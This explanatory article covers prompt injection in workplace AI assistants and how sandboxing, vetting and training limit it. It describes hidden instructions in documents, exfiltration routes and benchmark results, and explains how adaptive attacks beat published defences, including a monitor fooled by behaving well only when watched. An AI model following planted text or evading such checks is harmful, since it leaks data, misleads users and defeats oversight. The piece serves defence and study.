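# Prompt injection in workplace AI tools, and what sandboxing and vetted models change

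## How workplace AI tools read text, and how prompt injection misdirects them

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Workplace AI assistants combine a language model with ordinary software that fetches files and messages, passes them to the model, and acts on its output. Outsiders write much of what an office reads, including emails and suppliers' documents, so they can put instructions in text the model will process. If the assistant can also open internal files or send messages, those instructions may cause it to leak data or take an action that nobody in the organisation asked for.

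Staff may reach a workplace AI tool through a public website that nobody approved, a vendor's service under contract, or a model the organisation runs itself. The risk from prompt injection depends on what text reaches the model and what the surrounding software will then carry out. Who owns the server determines neither, so a model the organisation runs itself may offer more privacy but is not necessarily safer against prompt injection.

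### What the model receives

For example, a buyer at a manufacturing company might ask an AI purchasing assistant to compare three suppliers' offers for a part and recommend one. The assistant can open the offers, search the archive of existing contracts for earlier prices, and send email. Each of these abilities has an obvious business reason.

Before the model responds, the software assembles its input. It starts with the system instructions, standing text in which the developer sets out the assistant's job, its limits and the tools it may use. It then adds the buyer's request, followed by the offers and any passages from the contract archive that a search has matched to the request (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation). As the work continues, the software adds the results of each further search or other operation.

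Commercial assistants work in much the same way. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot adds material from the user's emails, chats and documents to the prompt before sending it to the model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Attached files and web results can also be added, according to Microsoft's support pages. A buyer who types one sentence may therefore send the model many pages, some of which she has never read.

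The software labels each part of the text by its source. According to OpenAI's guide to the format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), every message carries one of five role labels: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (whatever comes back from a search or other operation). The model ranks the roles in that order when instructions conflict, so a supplier's offer that arrives as a tool result ranks lowest. A small program converts the whole conversation, including the labels, into one list of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. But the model learned the ranking in training, and the format has no separate check on whether an instruction in the offer has overridden the buyer's.

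NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security flaws in these applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Vendors concede that the problem persists despite labels. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), a lawyer's account of the danger in litigation, reports that the providers Smith spoke to treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material but accept that no system can certify a document free of injection.

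The mix-up can happen without an attacker. *Prompt injection*, software developer Simon Willison's running series of blog posts, describes an accident from June 2024 (Willison, 2025). Someone had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's software. When a user asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil. The release notes included a sample prompt that told a model to play a witty gerbil, and the search retrieved that passage as the nearest match. The model then followed the prompt. Searches of this kind rank passages by similarity and always return something, even when nothing fits well.

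### How text becomes an action

A model only produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. Willison describes the usual workaround. The developer tells the model to write a set pattern whenever it needs something like a mailbox search. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, runs the search, and puts the results into the next input. The request is a tool call, and a model that can make such requests is an agent. In OpenAI's format, the model writes a function's name and arguments, then a marker that ends its turn. The surrounding software stops the model, runs the function, appends the result under the tool label, and sends the enlarged conversation back. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call.

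Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes a similar sequence in Copilot, where the model picks a function and its inputs based on everything gathered so far. For the purchasing assistant, that includes three documents written by people who want the order. An attacker needs only a sentence in plain English that leads the model to write the tool call itself. Developers could fairly easily filter out a tool call written by the attacker.

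Ordinary code still sits between the model's output and the outside world. Microsoft's Copilot runs safety, security and compliance checks on a response before the user sees it. A mail program can also refuse to send to an address outside the company, whatever the model has written. Such a protection is an external limit, meaning that software outside the model enforces it regardless of what has influenced the model. Model-level defences, by contrast, rely on a model's judgement.

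### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The demonstrations that made the problem famous involved no documents and no tools. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, would abandon a translation task if the passage for translation told it to write something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the flaw its name the next day. (The phrase had turned up on Twitter that May, but his post put it into circulation.)

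Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. A careless program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, and the database executes any command the visitor has slipped in. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, and Willison hoped the same separation would work for language models. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for instructions and input, but injection through the input field still worked. By April 2023 he thought a reliable separation would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the way models were then designed.

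Goodside's examples were direct injection, in which the person using the tool types or pastes the text that misdirects it. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the tool reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that someone with no access to a tool could steer it by leaving instructions in material it would later retrieve, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person using the tool. They built working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. An attacker can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. When Bing Chat was open in the browser's sidebar, text on the current page that the user could not see was enough to misdirect it. *Insights into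 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect injection and gives data theft and running malicious code as typical results.

Greshake and colleagues list another route, in which the attacker tricks a person into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chat. This is direct injection even though the person pasting is the victim, because "direct" and "indirect" describe how the text arrives, not who is to blame.

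In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and wants the model to produce something its safety rules forbid. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety filters. NIST instead classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as attacks by a system's primary user, and the techniques overlap in practice.

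Jailbreaks and prompt injections pose different risks to an office. Willison thinks the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from an injection depends entirely on what the application can do. Training a model to refuse dangerous content also does little to prevent injections, because an instruction to forward a contract to a new address may not look dangerous.

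### One offer with a hidden instruction

Suppose one of the three suppliers has added a few lines to its offer that are meant for an AI reader, in white type on a white page. Smith writes that text can also be hidden in minute fonts, document metadata, images and invisible characters. He reports two attempts from the courts. In Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer used white text in his filings to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him, and he lost his electronic filing privileges. In Brazil, lawyers put a command in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, but the system flagged and blocked the command. These cases show that people with a stake in a document do try this, but both attempts were crude enough to be caught, so they don't show how a careful one would fare.

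The easiest result for the supplier's lines to achieve is distorted output. The assistant might rank that supplier first or leave a penalty clause out of the comparison. This requires no tool call, only a buyer who trusts the summary. Greshake and colleagues warned of this use, in which the model is an easily manipulated layer between people and information, and they thought the risk was greater where the user would find the answer hard to verify. They also describe attacks that make a tool useless, which for the buyer is the extreme case of the same harm.

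The hidden lines could also lead the assistant to search the contract archive for competitors' prices and email them out. Moving data to a place its owner has not authorised is called exfiltration, and removing the email function would not necessarily prevent it. Willison points out that the web address of a link or an image can carry data, and that displaying an image is enough to send the request. The purchasing assistant has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

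The remaining kind of harm is unauthorised action. The assistant might tell a rival supplier that the tender has closed, or accept an offer in the buyer's name. Willison notes that his trifecta does not cover this kind of harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can take actions may cause it even without access to private data.

The assistant could already read the archive and send email, and the injection lets the supplier use those abilities without being granted any new permission. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its own. Microsoft states that Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user may open, so an injection in the buyer's session cannot fetch payroll files that are closed to the buyer. But if the buyer can open ten years of contracts, the hidden instruction can direct the assistant to any of them,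 even though comparing three offers requires only a handful.

### Protections an injection can weaken

Developers usually first try using the system instructions to tell the model to ignore any commands it finds in documents. In 2022, Goodside tried a version of this by warning GPT-3 that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and Willison shows that the model followed those directions anyway. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, but the warning is still text in the same sequence as the attack, and how well it works depends on how the model weighs the two. Refusals, which come from safety training, also depend on the model's judgement.

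Another safeguard is to have a person confirm each risky step. If the model decides when to ask, an injection may lead it not to. Software that always asks avoids this problem but relies on the person to check each request. Willison predicted in April 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He has since reported on an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and one permission request in each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automatic alternative to human approval, and paid testers presumably had little of their own at stake, so the rate may not carry over to a buyer approving an email to a supplier. Even so, it is very low for a safeguard that many products rely on.

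Some developers add a second model as a filter to check text for injections, but the filter has to read the attack to judge it. In 2022 Willison reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the planted text addressed both the filter and the model doing the translation, and the filter reported no injection.

In 2026 Willison, a persistent sceptic, wrote that the laboratories' training appeared to have made injection much harder, though he still advised against any system in which one success could do irreversible damage. External limits, by contrast, protect only the routes they block. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a setting in ChatGPT, restricts outbound network requests so that an injection cannot easily send data out, but OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach the model and affect the accuracy of an answer. In the purchasing example, such a setting might stop the contract prices from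 leaking but still leave the buyer with a rigged recommendation.

### Three arrangements, and two separate choices

The same doctored offer can reach a model under any of three arrangements.

An *unapproved public service* is a publicly available AI tool that staff use for work without the organisation's review or contract. The buyer pastes the offers into a personal chatbot account, perhaps with an old contract for comparison. She has moved company data outside the company without any injection, and the company has no say over what happens to it. The hidden lines can do less harm if the chatbot is not connected to the contract archive or the company mailbox, but they can still distort the comparison and perhaps expose whatever else she has pasted in.

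A *contracted service*, such as Copilot, is a vendor-run tool that the organisation has reviewed and uses under business terms and administrative controls. Microsoft commits not to train its foundation models on prompts and responses, and it logs interactions for audit. Those terms cover what the vendor does with the data, but they don't affect whether the model follows a supplier's hidden text. Access to mail and files makes the service useful but also increases what an injection can reach. Researchers have found prompt injection flaws in Copilot, including EchoLeak, which Microsoft has fixed.

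An *internally managed model* runs in an environment the organisation controls, on its own hardware or in its own cloud account, so prompts need not go to an outside AI vendor. The organisation may have to do more of the engineering, though. For example, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without its message format, which anyone building their own system to run the model must handle themselves. The supplier's offer still enters the model's input, as it would if the model ran elsewhere.

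The third arrangement doesn't automatically include a sandbox or a vetted model, though people often speak as if it did. The company has to decide on each separately. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach. Vetting means checking a model's origin, files, behaviour and terms of use before approval, and again after each change. A company can run a model on its own server without a sandbox, and give the assistant the buyer's whole mailbox and an open internet connection. It can also put a model of unknown origin inside a tight sandbox without vetting it. NIST notes that attackers can publish pre-trained models with hidden backdoors, and that researchers have found such backdoors surviving both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. The sandbox would limit what such a model could reach, but the buyer would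 still read its recommendation, which the backdoor could have influenced.

A company can also vet a model without sandboxing it, which is roughly what happens when it reviews a vendor's service carefully and then connects the service to all its systems. The review may establish that the model is what the vendor claims and that it resisted the attacks in a test, but reviewers cannot inspect an offer that a supplier has not yet written. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that output under an attacker's control can do less harm. This advice applies equally to models a company runs on its own hardware and models a vendor hosts.

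## Theory: why a model cannot guarantee the separation of instructions from data

Language models read instructions and data as one sequence, and nothing in their usual design guarantees that they will follow only the instructions. NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components therefore makes sense. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but it doesn't show that defences inside the model are useless.

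### One sequence of tokens

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ means that the software joins the two strings end to end. In the purchasing example, d is the three suppliers' offers. The model therefore receives the prompt and the offers as one input. If it took two separate inputs, F(p, d), its designers could build it to handle them differently.

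*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) describes what happens next. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, using the same lookup table for the whole sequence, so the word "send" starts out as the same numbers whether the buyer or a supplier wrote it. In the next stage, attention, the model updates each position with a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. When the model is about to write a tool call, that mix includes the supplier's offer as well as the buyer's request. If the model ignored the offer completely, it couldn't compare it with the others.

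The role labels described earlier are part of the same sequence, and Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker may forge them. Careful software can strip out forged labels, but a genuine label still works only if the model has learned to give it enough weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models have learned this. The study wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels, and used the results to build probes that detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a passage. When a passage's label conflicted with its writing style, the style had more influence on the assigned role. A model may therefore internally represent a few lines in a supplier's offer as coming from the buyer if they read like a buyer's request.

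### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier by name. In SQL injection, the database receives the program's text and the visitor's entry as one string, and uses the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values. If the entry contains punctuation that ends the value early, the database reads the rest of the entry as part of the command.

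A parameterised query prevents this in four steps:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command and fixes its structure, for example one search of one table for one name.
3. The program sends the visitor's entry separately, and the database attaches it to the placeholder.
4. The database runs the structure it has already fixed. It never parses the entry, so a command typed there is only an odd name that matches no supplier.

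Structural defences do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperformed detection.

Language models have nothing equivalent to the second step. English grammar doesn't mark whether a sentence is a command to the reader or a fact to report, and the model bases its actions on all the text it reads, including the offers. Some sentences are both. For example, "Quote this reference in all correspondence" is part of the offer's content, and the buyer may well want the assistant to comply. Attackers can exploit this overlap. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, more than crude attempts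 to override a prompt.

A developer can partly separate instructions from data when the job is narrow. If the software accepts only a number from the model that reads an offer, a sentence hidden in the offer cannot reach the rest of the system. It could still cause the model to report a false price, and the buyer would learn nothing about the penalty clause.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Inside a model, he writes, there is only the "next token", and methods that mark some text as data impose a distinction that the technology does not have built in. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword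 an instruction in endless ways. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had been built without protection. David C fears that AI tools will follow the same pattern, but with no complete fix available.

### A deputy that nobody can stop confusing

David C would rather developers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. In an ordinary case of that problem, a reporting program might have permission to write to every folder on a server. A clerk who may write to only one folder asks it to save a report over the payroll file, which is in another folder. If the program checks only its own permission, it overwrites the file. The remedy is to check the clerk's permission instead, which the program can do because the request includes the clerk's identity.

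A model's tool call has no single source. The purchasing assistant's next search may result from the buyer's request, an old contract and a line in one of the offers, and no record shows how much each contributed. The software can check only that the call came from the buyer's session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

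He passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Narisetty and colleagues describe a much older version, the Biba integrity model, in which a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a trusted action. Under such a rule, once the purchasing assistant had opened a supplier's offer, it could do only what that supplier could do, so it couldn't search the contract archive or write to anyone as the buyer. That would be much safer, but the buyer wanted a comparison with earlier prices. The software would have to fetch those prices before opening the offer and then block every route by which they might leak.

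### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the missing boundary a definition and a test. They treat a model g as having one place for instructions, s, and another for data, d. They then add a probe, x, which is a short unrelated request, to one place or the other. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

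sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how far apart two sets of likely outputs are. If a model joins its two inputs and treats the result as one text, the outputs are the same and the score is 0. A model gets a high score if it carries out the probe when it appears among the instructions but only processes it when it appears among the data.

Nobody can list every output a model might produce, so the practical score is based on whether one telltale word appears. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is almost certain to appear if the model answers the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. Among the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the score is the share where it does *not* appear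 when the probe is in the data.

They ran 9,160 such cases on nine models, all now old and most small. With no special precautions, scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Telling GPT-4 firmly to treat the data as data raised its score to 95.3%, although it still carried out hundreds of probes it should have left alone. (GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test cases, which may have inflated its scores.) Retraining the seven open models raised their average from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

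The low starting scores partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers put the data in the user's turn, where chat models normally find requests to answer. The researchers also say that experiments can never prove separation impossible. The results are good evidence that these older models lacked a dependable boundary between instructions and data, but they cannot show how often a current model would fail.

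*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model's architecture, and uses the same test. According to Pant and colleagues, it gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer. They count this as true separation, which seems generous, because they also argue that even perfect knowledge of a token's origin doesn't stop the token from influencing the next tool call.

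### Ranking sources as a trainable skill

OpenAI researchers are more hopeful. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) treat ranking instructions by source as a skill that a model can learn. Their rule starts with every possible response and works down the roles from system to tool, keeping only the responses that satisfy each role's instructions. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no acceptable response.

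During training, an attacker model wrote low-ranked messages that contradicted high-ranked ones, revising each message after seeing how the target model responded. A short program then checked whether the target had followed the higher-ranked instruction, and the target was rewarded if it had. The gains carried over to kinds of conflict absent from the training, and the share of tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. This suggests that training does more than patch known attacks. But following the higher-ranked instruction is still a learned tendency, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request despite the intended order.

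The rule also has a gap that better training wouldn't close. Read literally, it has the model discard only instructions that *conflict* with higher-priority ones. The buyer asked the model to recommend one of three suppliers, and "recommend us" in a supplier's offer is compatible with that request. The developer would have to state separately that text in an offer has no authority. Even then, a supplier could leave out the command and make false claims about its rivals instead.

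### What the impossibility proofs establish

Pant and colleagues claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model of the usual design. They begin with the best possible guess about whether a piece of the model's internal data came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the error rate of that guess is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model and 1 when they never overlap. With an invented TV of 0.9, the best guess would be wrong 5% of the time. At the level of single words the overlap is obvious, because both kinds of text use "the" and "send". For the later stages, where the model has taken context into account, the researchers *assume* some overlap and support the assumption with measurements on one small model.

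The researchers next point out that training covers a finite number of attacks, while an attacker can phrase the same content in unlimited ways. Good behaviour in training therefore cannot certify good behaviour on every phrasing. But the proof then treats a case that nobody has certified as a case where the model fails. That does not follow, because a model might behave correctly on an input that nobody tested. In the researchers' own trial, two small models refused all five attacks. The theorem also excludes any system in which an external policy engine decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

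*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result about wrappers, programs that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. The paper gives each prompt a danger score and calls it safe if the score is below a threshold. A wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged and treat similar prompts similarly. When a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to one whose score is exactly at the threshold, and which is therefore not safe, the wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, so it must leave that one unchanged too.

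Letting through a prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe is a modest failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, the researchers must also assume that danger rises faster near the line than the wrapper can reduce it. Real filters can avoid the result by rejecting a prompt outright, and the researchers state that the result does not cover training, architectural changes or checks on the output.

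Narisetty and colleagues write that the defensible claim is "no guarantee", not that defences inside the model always fail, and this seems right. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI similarly says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A low failure rate in tests is therefore worth having, but an organisation should design its systems on the assumption that some attack will eventually get through.

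### Limiting the combination of abilities

If a model may always follow the wrong text, a designer can still limit the harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine all three parts of the trifecta, since data theft needs all three. He notes that when researchers report such flaws, vendors usually block the route by which data leaves, but this does not protect people who combine tools themselves. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three abilities: it could read public messages from strangers, open private projects, and publish changes containing the private material. Willison also dismisses products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security.

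Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, it must have human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant. With A and B, it can read strangers' messages and the whole inbox, but can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. With B and C, it can act freely, but can read mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it works in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

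*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, posting as simonw, 2025) argues that the last combination, A and C, can still allow harmful actions, but acknowledges that adding an exception would make the rule less simple. Human approval is also a weak fallback if people click through the prompts, as most of the developers in Anthropic's test did. Meta itself warns that users may confirm actions blindly.

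Neither framework prevents distorted output, such as a rigged recommendation, and Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer as outside its rule.

### Breaking expected harm into factors

A rough formula shows where each protection acts:

expected monthly loss = outside texts read × share carrying an attack × chance the model follows it × chance the action is permitted × loss per incident

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 outside texts a month, 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and the model follows 5% of the hostile ones. If the software permits every action, there are 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 incidents a month, or one every 20 months. If the software permits only 2% of the actions attackers want, the rate drops to 0.001 a month, or one about every 83 years. If each incident costs $40,000, the expected loss falls from $2,000 a month to $40.

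| Factor | Vetting the model | Sandboxing | Private hosting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside texts read | No change | Lower if it blocks sources such as the open web | No change |
| Share carrying an attack | No change | Lower if the blocked sources are the more hostile ones | No change |
| Chance the model follows | Lower if tests lead to a more resistant model | No change | Depends on the model chosen |
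| Chance the action is permitted | No change | Lower | No change |
| Loss per incident | No change | Lower if fewer files and credentials are within reach | Little change |

Private hosting may even increase the risk from injection if the organisation replaces a well-trained commercial model with a weaker one. Connecting a contracted service to the company's mail and files can also increase the risk, because the assistant reads more outside text, has access to more data that could leak, and has more ways to act on injected instructions.

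Attackers are less passive than the formula implies. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, someone who sends twenty different versions has a 64% chance that the model follows at least one. An attacker who learns which actions the software permits can also aim for those, so the 2% offers much less protection than it seems to.

Distorted output needs a separate calculation because the software always permits showing the buyer an answer. With the same invented numbers, the buyer would receive 0.05 rigged comparisons a month whether the sandbox permitted all other actions or only 2% of them.

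## Controlled tests of model-level defences: training, filters and adaptive attackers

Training and filters mainly affect one factor in the expected loss, the chance that the model follows an attack it reads. Researchers estimate that chance by planting attacks in simulated workplaces and counting how many succeed. The estimate for the same defence can be 1% or above 95%, depending on how hard the attacker tries.

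### How an injection test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated workplace that later researchers have reused. It has email, a calendar, file storage, a chat system, a bank and a travel agency, all filled with invented data. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the assistant to count and summarise her appointments on a certain day, while the attacker wants it to email a security code to an outside address. The test software plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write and where the assistant will look while doing the user's task.

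The assistant then works through the task, making tool calls as it would in an office. When it finishes, an ordinary program checks whether the answer was right and whether the security code left the mailbox. The researchers did not use a second language model to judge the results, because a successful injection might mislead that model too.

They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when there is no attack.
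- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The utility scores are needed because an assistant that refused to open any email would get a perfect security score but be useless. Weak models can also look safer than they are. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

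The first version of *AgentDojo* had 97 user tasks and 629 task-attack combinations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has since grown to more than 900 combinations. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, did what the attacker wanted in up to 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the chat system, where attackers controlled much of what the assistant read, and 0% for one goal that required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data. When the planted text addressed GPT-4o by a rival model's name, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%. An attack success rate therefore describes a model facing particular tasks and attack texts, and may change a lot if any of these change.

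### The main defences

The simplest defences change only the prompt. One, often called spotlighting, puts special markers around outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the supplier's offer is no longer the last thing the model reads.

Developers can also retrain the model. Besides the instruction-hierarchy training described earlier, they use adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for completing the user's task despite them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes training Gemini this way, with injections that an automated attack system wrote to extract sensitive information. It reports that attacks succeeded less often afterwards, with no significant loss on normal tasks.

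Detection filters are second models, usually much smaller than the main model, which they leave unchanged. The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised so many false alarms that the assistant did significantly less useful work.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these defences on agents that work by typing commands into a computer, using 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs. On a subset chosen because attacks often succeeded there, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time against filters designed for chat safety. Firmer instructions in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did less useful work.

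That is a large gain for a few lines of text, but the attacks came from prepared templates that nobody had rewritten to get around the firmer instructions.

### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

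In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. Another used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve the attacking model. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

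| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Prompt wording | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
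| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The two prompt-wording defences let as few as 1% of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks succeed, and MetaSecAlign let through a reported 2%. These tests mostly measured whether a defence stopped attacks its designers could already have seen.

The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the model twice on the same documents, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise them. If both runs produce the same tool call, the documents must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. The researchers' program found planted texts that made the model behave well whenever it was only summarising. The harmful tool call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON raised no alarm.

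Filters failed because many successful attack texts presented the attacker's action as a routine office rule, such as a logging step that company policy required. A filter that blocked all such sentences would also block a great deal of real correspondence. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and against filters the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a supplier sending an offer to a company usually cannot. The percentages also come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The study does show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants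 collectively succeeded in all of them.

### A public competition

Most of those defences were research prototypes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on a competition to attack 13 leading models, with a prize pool of $40,000. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers.

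The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, which covered office tools, programming and agents that operate a screen. An attack usually counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

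Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model matters, but general ability was a poor guide to resistance. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard science test, yet attacks against it succeeded 4.8% of the time.

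The published success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 depends on which attacks are counted. The 0.5% rate makes the model look safer than it is because it includes every failed attempt by every participant, including beginners. At least one attack on the model succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that in another Gray Swan test, which used attacks described as "very strong", a single attempt against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time.

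In the replays, attacks also transferred between models, mostly in one direction. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which assistant a company uses.

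Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. This is only partly convincing because, although real attackers usually know less, a skilled one may do far better than the average participant. The competition also did not allow attacks that build up over several exchanges, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

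Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. A newer contest offers prizes for breaking agents inside the software that customers use, which should be a better test of finished products than testing the model alone.

### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues suggest that training failed because the defences they broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave real protection only when the attacks kept improving during training.

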